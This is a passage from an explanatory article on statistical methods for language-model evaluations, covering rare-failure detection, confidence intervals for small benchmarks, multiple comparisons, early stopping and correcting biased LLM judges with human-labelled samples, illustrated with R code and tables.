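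| Scenarios | Runs of each | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 39% |
| 100 | 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 50 | 9.5% |

Ten scenarios will probably include none of the vulnerable ones, and running the same ten more times won't change that. Finding no failures is then weak evidence of safety. Even if 50 runs of a vulnerable scenario always exposed it, finding no failures in ten scenarios would give a 95% upper limit of about 26% on the share of scenarios that are vulnerable.

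A few lines of R are enough to compare such plans:

```r
sees_failure <- function(scenarios, runs) {
  vulnerable <- rbinom(scenarios, 1, 0.01)
  failures   <- rbinom(scenarios, runs, 0.10 * vulnerable)
  any(failures > 0)
}

mean(replicate(10000, sees_failure(scenarios = 10, runs = 50)))
```

If every scenario has the same failure rate of one in 1,000, running ten scenarios 50 times each is as likely to reveal a failure as running 500 scenarios once each. For a given number of runs, spreading them over more randomly chosen scenarios can't reduce the chance of seeing a failure, so repeating scenarios helps with detection only when new ones are expensive.

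Repeated runs can also measure how risky each scenario is. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first figure was also 1.6% but the second was 63.9%, a difference between the models that did not show up with a single answer per request.

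These results suggest that many requests carry a small risk of a harmful answer, unlike in the example above, where 1% of scenarios were vulnerable. Grading errors could account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer were safe. However, the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its general error rate is probably much lower than one in 10,000.

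Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model counts as 1/100 of a failure. Averaging these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of finding a failure in 500 answers. The method requires access to the model's internals,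 so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a closed model.

It also doesn't remove the need for many scenarios. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording may therefore be little help in predicting failures under another.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) use the differences between queries to forecast failures in a much larger deployment. They estimate the failure probability of every query in a test set and take the ten highest. They then fit a straight line relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, where p is the highest failure probability expected among that many queries, and extend the line to the size of the deployment.

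Suppose the riskiest query in 100 fails once in a million runs, and the riskiest in 1,000 fails once in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries raises p from 10^−6 to 10^−4, which reduces the size of the exponent by a third. The straight line implies that each further tenfold increase reduces the exponent by a third of its current value. The riskiest query in 10,000 would then fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

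Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly instead of sampling many answers, so each query took little compute. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across their tests of the riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

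A factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so a different test set can change them considerably. They assume that users' queries resemble the tested ones, so they no longer apply if users find a new kind of attack after release.

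## Which intervals and tests keep their stated error rates?

The plans so far rely on 95% intervals containing the true value about 95% of the time. On a small benchmark, the usual interval can contain it far less often, and we can calculate its exact coverage without simulation.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks in a population, and evaluators test it once on each of 10 independent tasks. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible score, and the table shows two 95% intervals for each score. The normal interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval is explained below.

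| Tasks solved | Chance | Normal interval | Contains 90%? | Wilson interval | Contains 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 100% to 100% | no | 72% to 100% | yes |
| 9 | 38.7% | 71% to 109% | yes | 60% to 98% | yes |
| 8 | 19.4% | 55% to 105% | yes | 49% to 94% | yes |
| 7 | 5.7% | 42% to 98% | yes | 40% to 89% | no |
| 6 | 1.1% | 29.6% to 90.4% | yes | 31% to 83% | no |
| 5 or fewer | 0.2% | below 90% | no | below 90% | no |

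The normal interval contains the true score when the model solves 6, 7, 8 or 9 tasks, and the chances of those results add up to only 65%. Most of the shortfall comes from perfect scores. When the model solves all 10 tasks, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0 / 10) = 0, so the interval has no width and contains only 100%. The Wilson interval contains the true score when the model solves 8, 9 or 10 tasks, so its coverage is 93%.

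The normal interval fails because it calculates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson interval tries out every possible true score, calculates the standard error that each one would imply, and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. A true score of 90% implies a standard error of 9.5 points on 10 tasks, so a perfect result is only about one standard error away and 90% stays in the interval. With k tasks solved out of n, the result is

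(k + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96) / (n + 3.84)

A few lines of R calculate both coverages:

```r
k      <- 0:10
score  <- k / 10
chance <- dbinom(k, 10, 0.9)

normal <- abs(score - 0.9) <= 1.96 * sqrt(score * (1 - score) / 10)
wilson <- abs(score - 0.9) <= 1.96 * sqrt(0.9 * 0.1 / 10)

sum(chance[normal])    # 0.65
sum(chance[wilson])    # 0.93
```

### Simulated benchmarks with a few questions

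In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) looked for the same problem in a wider range of small evaluations. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal interval for large samples. In their simplest simulation, the questions are independent and the model's true score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. They drew 100 true scores and, for each one, generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then compared five kinds of interval on these 80,000 datasets.

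The normal and bootstrap intervals had coverage well below the stated level on small datasets. Like the normal interval, the bootstrap interval has zero width when the score is perfect, since resampling ten correct answers always gives ten correct answers. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage, was wider than necessary. In the 10-task example above, it would contain the true score 98.7% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval came close to their stated coverage at every dataset size.

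A Bayesian interval starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true score is before the data are seen. Evaluators update the prior with the results and take the middle 95% of the updated distribution. If the prior treats all scores as equally plausible, the updated distribution after k successes in n tasks is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For the model with a true score of 90%, this interval contains the true score for the same results as the Wilson interval, so its coverage is also 93%.

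Bowyer and colleagues show coverage in graphs, but we can calculate the normal interval's average coverage exactly for their simplest simulation, in which all true scores are equally likely. Every number of correct answers is then equally likely too, so with three questions, half of the datasets have all answers right or all answers wrong, and the normal interval's average coverage is about 50%. With ten questions it is about 77%.

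The simulation's good result for the Bayesian interval shows only that the method works when its assumptions about true scores are correct, which evaluators can't count on. If the analysis uses the same prior that generated the true scores, a 95% Bayesian interval has an average coverage of exactly 95% at every sample size.

Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true scores concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%, while the analysis still assumed that all scores were equally likely. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on small datasets, which is fairly harmless, and the problem largely disappeared as the datasets grew. The intervals can also miss the true score too often when it is close to 100%, as it often is on older benchmarks. If a model's true score is 98% and it attempts 10 tasks, the Bayesian interval contains the true score only 82% of the time, because it misses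 whenever the model fails any task.

The Wilson interval has similar dips in coverage. With 10 tasks, its coverage is 98% when the true score is 98%, but 84% when the true score is 98.3%. The number of solved tasks is always whole, so a tiny change in the true score can put it outside the interval computed from a fairly common result. Averaging coverage over many true scores hides these dips, so evaluators who expect a high score should simulate several fixed true scores in that range and check the worst coverage as well as the average.

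### Small benchmarks with shared sources or two models

In the second simulated world, questions came in groups of five, as if each group shared a passage of text. The datasets had 10, 30, 100 or 300 questions, so the smallest had two groups and the largest had 60. Intervals that ignored the groups were far too narrow. The normal interval with a correction for groups also had too little coverage on small datasets. With two groups, the correction estimates the variation between groups from two averages. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size.

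Again, this method was given the distribution that had generated the data. The simulated grouping was also very strong. A parameter d controls how similar the groups are, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(d + 1). Bowyer and colleagues drew d from a distribution with a mean of 1, which puts the median intraclass correlation at about 0.59. Fewer than 2% of their simulated benchmarks have a correlation below 0.2, the value we used earlier for code repositories. The results are a good reason for caution about benchmarks with only a few sources, but they probably overstate the problem for benchmarks with weaker correlation within each source.

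The third simulation compared two models on the same questions. Each model's true score was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the correlation linking their answers was equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. All the non-Bayesian methods tested had too little coverage on small datasets. But half of these simulated pairs have a negative correlation, so one model tends to do better on the questions where the other does worse, whereas real models' question scores are usually positively correlated. Most simulated pairs would also differ by much more than the few points that usually separate competing models.

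Some metrics, such as the F-score, have no simple standard error. Bowyer and colleagues compared Bayesian and bootstrap intervals for the F-score and found that the bootstrap interval had too little coverage on small datasets. The Bayesian interval is easy to calculate by drawing thousands of plausible rates of true matches, false matches and missed matches, and computing the F-score from each draw.

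### Is the normal interval good enough for large benchmarks?

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of questions. If a model solves 1,800 of 2,000 independent tasks, the normal interval runs from 88.7% to 91.3% and the Wilson interval from 88.6% to 91.2%. The normal interval's formula also extends easily to tasks that share a source, repeated runs and paired comparisons, and readers can often recalculate the interval from a published score and the number of tasks.

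Bowyer and colleagues reply that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large datasets, so evaluators may as well always use them. I agree for a single pass rate, where the Wilson interval takes no extra work. For more complicated designs, a Bayesian analysis needs a model of how the tasks relate to each other, and that model can be wrong too.

When a score is near 100%, even a benchmark with many tasks can have too few failures for the normal interval to be accurate. With 100 independent tasks and a true score of 90%, the 95% normal interval has about 93% coverage and the 95% Wilson interval about 94%. If the true score is 98%, the model fails only two tasks on average, and coverage is about 87% for the normal interval and 95% for the Wilson interval. Evaluators also often report scores for parts of a benchmark, which can contain very few tasks. FrontierMath, a collection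 of hard mathematics problems, had about 300 problems in 23 categories when Bowyer and colleagues wrote, and some categories had fewer than three.

### Checking intervals on real results

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval and a test for small evaluations. The package can also correct for errors by LLM judges, which the next section covers. Arawjo chose its methods by simulating datasets of 15 to 100 items with three kinds of score: pass or fail, a number between 0 and 1, and a rating from 1 to 5.

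The package does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items. This limit is partly a judgement call. Arawjo describes it as "loosely informed" by the simulations, in which controlling false positives without losing power was hardest at 15 items.

Arawjo also tested the intervals on real results, which Bowyer and colleagues' main simulations did not include. The data came from 15 model-benchmark pairs in a public collection and new runs of six models on nine benchmarks. As in the resampling described earlier, Arawjo treated the average over each full set of results as the true score and checked how often intervals from small samples contained it. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for pass-or-fail scores.

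| Interval | Simulated, 15 items | Real, 15 items | Simulated, 100 items | Real, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One model's score** | | | | |
| Normal | 69.1% | 84.9% | 91.3% | 94.9% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 85.5% | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 96.1% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| **Difference between two models** | | | | |
| Bootstrap | 62.9% | 83.0% | 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Bayesian paired | 98.6% | 97.1% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
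| Bonett-Price | 99.2% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 96.8% |

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. The simulated results support this, but on the real data the bootstrap's coverage was close to 95% with 80 items. The results differ because of the scenarios chosen for the simulation. Seven of the twelve simulated pass rates are within 10 points of 0 or 100%, where the bootstrap performs worst. Some of the simulated model pairs are even more unusual. In one, the first model alone solves 0.1% of the items, the second alone solves 38.4%, and they never both solve the same item.

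Extreme cases help find a method's weaknesses, but their average is a poor guide to how often a typical evaluation goes wrong. Bootstrap intervals are clearly a bad choice for 15 or 30 items. For 80 or 100 items with scores well away from 0 and 100%, the real data give little reason to worry about them. The Wilson interval does well in every column, so the advice to use it for a single pass rate holds whichever of these scenarios is more realistic.

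The Bonett-Price interval, which Arawjo recommends for the difference between two models' pass rates, fixes the paired version of the zero-width problem. Suppose two models get identical results on all 20 tasks. Every task's difference is zero, so the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary task that only the first model solves and one that only the second solves, then applies the usual formula to all 22 tasks. The interval becomes ±12.6 points, a much more sensible width for 20 tasks.

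Bowyer and colleagues proposed the Bayesian paired method in the table. Arawjo prefers Bonett-Price because its lowest coverage in any simulated case was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method. But Bonett-Price has less power. Averaged over the simulations, it detected real differences 20.4% of the time, compared with 24.4% for the Bayesian method. False positive rates were well under 5% for both, at 1.2% for Bonett-Price and 2.3% for the Bayesian method, so a team that cares mainly about finding improvements could reasonably choose the Bayesian method.

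Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, even though more data should help. The likely cause is the way the software calculates the interval. It draws 10,000 possible pairs of true scores from the prior and gives more weight to those that fit the data. As the dataset grows, fewer draws fit it well, so the interval depends on only a few of them. If this explanation is right, more draws or a better sampling method would fix the problem.

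For scores between 0 and 1, Arawjo recommends a *t*-interval calculated on a transformed scale and converted back, so it can't extend below 0 or above 1. In the simulations, this interval contained a single model's true average 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the bootstrap. The recommendations for 1-to-5 ratings are based only on simulations, because Arawjo struggled to find large benchmarks that use them.

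Significance tests had fewer problems than intervals. For pass-or-fail results, the package uses McNemar's mid-p test, a variant of the earlier exact test that counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example of five changes that are all improvements, this lowers the p-value from 6.25% to 3.1%. The mid-p test is less conservative, and its false positive rate can slightly exceed 5% for some numbers of disagreements. For other scores, the package uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two models by size.

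### Comparing many models or prompts

Comparing eight prompts with one another means testing 28 pairs. If all eight are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level is about 51%. (For 28 independent tests it would be 76%, but these tests overlap because each prompt appears in seven of them.)

The *family-wise error rate* is the chance of at least one false positive among all the comparisons. The *Šidák correction* controls it by widening each interval. For 28 comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 0.95^(1/28), or 99.8%, which makes it about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval. Arawjo recommends this correction for intervals in small evaluations. With it, average coverage for all comparisons together was at least 95% for every type of score and sample size, although coverage in the worst single case was 89.7%.

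The package uses less conservative methods for p-values. Shaffer's procedure uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible. For example, if A and B truly differ, C can't equal both. With at least 30 items, evaluators can use the Romano-Wolf procedure, which resamples the data to account for the correlation between the tests.

In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small language model sorted 120 customer-support tickets with each of eight prompts, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to imitate a small evaluation. The highest-scoring prompt in a draw was suboptimal 43% of the time. With bootstrap intervals, even after the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 pairwise intervals missed its true difference in about 90% of the draws. With Bonett-Price intervals and the same correction, this happened in only 0.6%.

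But 0.6% is far below the 5% that the method allows, and this excess caution makes it harder to rule out worse prompts. The corrected intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws with 20 tickets, compared with 97% with 80 tickets. The 97% may be too high for new tickets. If Arawjo drew the 80 without replacement, each sample contained two-thirds of the tickets that defined the truth, and the estimates would vary only about 58% as much as estimates from 80 fresh tickets.

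Evaluators lose less power to this correction if they make fewer comparisons. If they only need to decide whether any of seven new prompts beats the current one, they can correct for seven comparisons instead of all 28 pairs of the eight prompts.

### Reporting the best of many configurations

Developers often try many prompts or settings and report the score of the best one. That score is usually partly luck, a problem called the *winner's curse*. Suppose eight prompts all have a true score of 60%, and each is tested on its own 100 tasks. The highest of the eight scores will be about 67% on average, and its 95% interval will contain 60% in only about 82% of repetitions. Testing all the prompts on the same tasks reduces the overestimate, because an easy set of tasks helps every prompt. If the prompts' results have a correlation of 0.62, the best score will be about 64% on average.

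A simple solution is to choose the prompt using half of the tasks and report its score on the other half. The second score is unbiased for the chosen prompt, but it comes from half as many tasks, and a different split might have led to a different choice.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method that repeats this split. After the search for good prompts ends, SIREN fixes the shortlist and makes ten random splits of a separate set of tasks into halves. In each split, the first half sets each prompt's weight and the second half provides the scores. SIREN averages the results and calculates an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the selection and the scores.

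Soft weights avoid a sharp choice between prompts that are almost tied. In a simulation of near ties, intervals based on picking a single winner had 89.8% coverage, while coverage for those based on soft weights ranged from 93.7% to 96.0%.

Zhang and colleagues then ran 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, using two search methods and four search budgets, for a total of 176 combinations. They compared each reported score with a common reference, the average result of SIREN's own rule over 100,000 random splits. The best prompt's score exceeded this reference by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average difference from the reference was at most 0.2 points. SIREN agreed with the reference on whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 167 of the 176 combinations, compared with 109 for the best prompt's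 score.

These figures overstate the winner's curse. SIREN weights each prompt in proportion to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two prompts that score 40% and 30% therefore get weights of 52% and 48%, so the reference is close to a plain average over the shortlist. The best prompt's score should be higher than that average even without luck. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 points for SIREN, and both gave the right direction in 165 of 176 combinations.

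On these benchmarks, picking the winner caused little error in estimating how well it would do. The choice of estimand mattered much more. A company that will deploy the best prompt wants to know that prompt's score, but SIREN with these weights estimates a different quantity. The winner's curse should be worse with fewer tasks or more candidates. Evaluators can check their own case by including the search in the simulation. Each repetition then generates results for all the candidates, picks a winner and compares its reported score with its true one.

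### Stopping when the result looks clear

Running an evaluation in batches and stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant seems like a sensible way to save money. But every extra test is another chance for a false positive. If two models are equally good and evaluators test the difference at the 5% level after each of several equal batches, the overall false positive rate is approximately as follows:

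| Number of tests | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Evaluators who keep adding tasks and retesting without limit will eventually find a significant difference between two identical models. With five tests, they find one 14% of the time, and the ordinary 95% interval when they stop excludes the true difference of zero equally often.

Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. In the comparison of models A and B, the full plan has 385 tasks and the true difference is 6 points. If the evaluators look at the results after every 77 tasks, the standard error at the first look is about 4.8 points, so an observed difference must be at least 9.4 points to be significant. Every evaluation that stops there in B's favour therefore reports at least one and a half times the true improvement.

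The simplest solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. For five equally spaced looks, requiring 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%. To keep 80% power, the maximum number of tasks must rise from 385 to about 473, though many evaluations will stop well before that. A *confidence sequence* lets evaluators look whenever they like. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. Each interval is therefore wider than an ordinary 95% interval.

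A simulation can check a stopping rule before anyone uses it. The program below compares two equally good models that disagree on 18% of tasks:

```r
false_alarm <- function(looks, threshold) {
  difference <- sample(c(-1, 0, 1), max(looks), replace = TRUE,
                       prob = c(0.09, 0.82, 0.09))
  z <- cumsum(difference)[looks] / sqrt(cumsum(difference^2)[looks])
  any(abs(z) >= threshold, na.rm = TRUE)
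}

looks <- c(77, 154, 231, 308, 385)
mean(replicate(10000, false_alarm(looks, threshold = 1.96)))
mean(replicate(10000, false_alarm(looks, threshold = 2.41)))
```

The simulation has to use the stopping rule that the evaluators will actually follow. If they would also stop when a model looks hopeless, or add another 100 tasks when the p-value is 0.07, the code has to include those decisions. Stopping because the money has run out doesn't distort the error rates, as long as the results didn't influence how quickly the evaluators spent it.

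## What happens when the grader or the answer key is wrong?

The intervals and tests in the previous section take every mark at face value. Real graders make mistakes. To include these in a simulated world, evaluators need two rates: r, the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and a, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A model with a true score of θ then has an expected measured score of

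measured score = θ(1 − r) + (1 − θ)a

In code, this takes one function, which evaluators can call in the measurement step of a declared design:

```r
grade <- function(right, r, a) {
  rbinom(length(right), 1, ifelse(right == 1, 1 - r, a))
}
```

Whether an imperfect grader overstates or understates a model's score depends on how good the model is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. It overstates true scores below 75% and understates those above. The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true score is a/(a + r), where a is the share of wrong answers accepted and r is the share of right answers rejected. In their simulations with 1,000 test answers, the ordinary 95% confidence interval almost never contained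 the true score, except at a few values of that score.

### When both models face the same error rates

In the running example, model A truly solves 60% of tasks and model B 66%. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones from both models, their measured scores are 58% and 62.8%, and the difference shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. When the share of right answers rejected (r) and the share of wrong answers accepted (a) are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − a, which is 0.8 here.

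The mistakes also add noise. If they are independent, the models get different marks on 29.5% of tasks instead of 18%, because the grader sometimes marks one right and the other wrong when both solved the task or both failed it. With 200 tasks, power falls from 52% to about 24%, and reaching 80% power takes about 998 tasks instead of 385. The false positive rate stays at 5%, since two equally good models still have equal expected scores.

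### When the rates differ

Now suppose two models each truly solve 60% of tasks. The grader passes 90% of right answers from both, but it accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 20% of the second's. The measured scores are

- first model: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%
- second model: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

If each model attempts a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, and a test falsely reports a significant difference about 13% of the time. With 2,000 tasks per model, the standard error falls to 1.5 points and the false positive rate rises to about 73%. Adding tasks makes a false positive more likely because the estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value.

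Evaluators can check this with the function above:

```r
false_finding <- function(n) {
  first  <- grade(rbinom(n, 1, 0.60), r = 0.10, a = 0.10)
  second <- grade(rbinom(n, 1, 0.60), r = 0.10, a = 0.20)
  t.test(first, second)$p.value <= 0.05
}

mean(replicate(10000, false_finding(200)))
mean(replicate(10000, false_finding(2000)))
```

Pairing raises the false positive rates because it removes noise but not bias. If both models attempt the same tasks and truly differ on 18% of them, the rates are about 17% and 89%. The first model would need a true score of 65% to match the second.

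LLM judges can produce gaps like this because they tend to favour certain kinds of answer, such as long or confident ones, or their own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the rates for two small open models on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
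|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| True score | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Score from the judge | 69.9% | 82.6% |

Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but the judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind (95% interval: 7.9 to 17.3). This setup probably makes the judge look worse than it is. Fiedler told the judge to accept only accurate and sufficient reasoning, but counted a rejection as a mistake whenever the final answer matched the key. The judge is therefore marked wrong when it rejects poor reasoning that ends in a correct guess.

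If evaluators know the two rates, they can reverse the formula:

true score = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For the second model above, this gives (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 60%, which is correct. But evaluators who estimated the rates on the first model and reused them would get (0.62 − 0.10)/0.80 = 65%, and the false gap would grow from 4 points to 5. Reusing rates is tempting because people then don't have to mark a second model's answers. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology scores with Qwen's rates, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33. Using each model's own rates avoided this confident error, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points. For Gemma, 1 − r − a was only 0.09, so the correction multiplied every sampling error by more than ten.

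### Why high agreement with people is not enough

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with human markers on a small sample. A common measure is *Cohen's kappa* (κ), the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The grader in the two-model example marks 88% of the answers correctly. Chance alone would produce 52% agreement, so κ is (0.88 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.75. A widely used convention calls this "substantial agreement", but with 2,000 tasks per model the grader produces a false finding 73% of the time.

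Arawjo simulated comparisons in which the conditions were equal but the judge was biased. For pass-or-fail marks, ordinary tests had a lower false positive rate when κ was higher, but the rate was still about 37% at κ = 0.81, which is conventionally called "almost perfect". For ratings from 1 to 5, the rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99. These rates depend on how much bias Arawjo put into the simulated judges, so we can't use them to estimate how many published comparisons are wrong.

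Simple arithmetic can explain the peak at high agreement. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds 0.2 to every score in one of two equally good groups of 200 answers. If the judge's marks also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the true scores within each group is 0.71 and the false positive rate is about 29%. If the noise is only 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.98 and the false positive rate rises to about 50%, because the same bias is more likely to produce a statistically significant difference when there is less noise. Even agreement measures that count the shift as disagreement fall only slightly, in this case from about 0.98 to 0.97.

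One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses 860 real essays on four topics by American students learning English. An imaginary researcher who wants to know whether writing quality differs by topic averages the ratings of six LLM judges from six providers, and has two people rate 30 random essays per topic as a check. Agreement is substantial (κ = 0.66). The judges' ratings differ significantly by topic overall (p = 0.0002) and between three of the six pairs of topics. But trained human raters had scored all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, which was enough to produce the significant result.

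Arawjo picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the demonstration shows that careful researchers can be misled this way but not that they usually are. A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, with synthetic data, a prompt that makes text plainer and shorter improves its quality by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge rewards length and scores the change at −0.08.

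### Correcting the judge with a human-labelled sample

*Prediction-powered inference* keeps the judge's marks but uses a smaller set of human labels to measure the judge's average error. For a mean, the formula is

corrected score = p − (1/m) × Σ(judge's mark − human label)

where p is the judge's average mark on n answers, and the sum covers m other answers that both the judge and people have marked. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased for any n and m, provided that both sets come from the same population, and gives its variance:

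variance = p(1 − p)/n + [(1 − θ)a + θr − (p − θ)²]/m

For the second model above, the judge marks 2,000 answers and passes 62%. People then label 200 more. On average, 120 of these are right, and the judge passes 108 of them along with 16 of the 80 wrong ones. That makes 124 passes, which is 4 too many, or 2 points, so the corrected score is 60%. For the first model, the judge passes 116 of 200 labelled answers, which is 4 too few, so the same correction raises its score from 58% to 60%. This removes the false gap between the models without anyone having to find out what kind of answer the judge prefers.

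The human labels remove the bias, but they also limit the precision. The second model's corrected score has a standard error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 labels alone and 1.1 for the judge's marks alone. If evaluators correct both models' scores this way, the minimum detectable effect is about 10.6 points. They might have expected 4.3 if they had treated the judge's 2,000 marks as correct. Even with unlimited judge marks, the minimum detectable effect would be 9.7 points, so a plan for this kind of evaluation should start from the number of human labels.

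A very poor judge can make the corrected estimate less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ, usually between 0 and 1:

corrected score = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the n answers − judge's average on the m labelled ones)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The software estimates λ from the data. With the best weight, the approximate value of the labels is

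effective labels = m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human labels, and N is the total number of answers that the judge has marked. In the example, ρ² is about 0.5 for the second model, so its 200 labels are worth about 366.

Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6. At that level, labels combined with a judge are worth roughly as much as 1.5 times as many labels alone. When ρ² is below 0.2, or κ is below about 0.43, the judge adds almost nothing. A corrected test keeps its error rate even with a poor judge, so these thresholds concern only whether the judge saves enough labelling to be worth using. The gain can be modest even when ρ² meets the threshold. With 30 labels, 300 answers and ρ² = 0.4, a judge is worth about 17 extra labels, and labelling 17 more answers may be easier than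 building and checking a judge.

In the essay example, the corrected test gives p = 0.31. Arawjo made 300 random draws of essays to label, and the corrected test found a difference in 5% of them. The uncorrected test found one in every draw because it doesn't use the human labels. Analysing only the human labels would have been just as safe, but it would have provided 30 labels per topic instead of the equivalent of 47.

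### When the correction fails

The guarantee depends on drawing the labelled answers at random from the ones being evaluated. Evaluators may prefer to check only the answers that the judge passed, since those decide the score. For the second model, 8 of every 62 passes are wrong, so checking only passes gives an average judge error of 12.9 points and a "corrected" score of 49%. Checking only failures gives 78%. Both are much further from the true 60% than the uncorrected 62%. Arawjo advises teams that can't sample at random to disclose this and use paired tests, which were the most robust in the simulations.

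Old labels can cause a similar error. Suppose the labelled answers come from an easier set of tasks, where the model is right 90% of the time. The judge's mistakes are then mostly rejections of right answers, so its average error is −7 points and the correction raises the score from 62% to 69%. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer the formula based on the two error rates, which stays valid when the share of right answers changes. But that formula is valid only if the rates themselves stay the same, and Fiedler's results give good reason to doubt this when the labels come from a different model. Labelling a fresh random sample of each model's answers avoids both problems but costs more.

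Too few labels are also a problem. The evalstats minimum of 15 items applies to the labels for each condition too, and Arawjo advises at least 30. Perfect agreement on a small sample is particularly misleading. If the judge matches all 30 labels, the estimated correction and its estimated variance are both zero, but a judge that is wrong 9% of the time would match all 30 in about 6% of samples. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers per condition, with one mistake in each direction, much as the Bonett-Price interval does.

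Evaluators must also keep the labels used for the correction separate from those used to improve the judge. If they adjust the judge's prompt after seeing where it disagrees with people, the judge will do better on those answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. The method treats the human labels as the truth, so any mistakes in those labels remain in the result.

Even with randomly chosen labels and separate data, a single evaluation can be wrong by chance. On Fiedler's biology questions, PPI++ was the only method to find that Gemma was better, but it put the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true value. All of these estimates used labels from the same random third of the questions, and with such a poor judge, PPI++ depends mainly on the labelled questions. It may have overestimated the lead because that third happened to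 favour Gemma.

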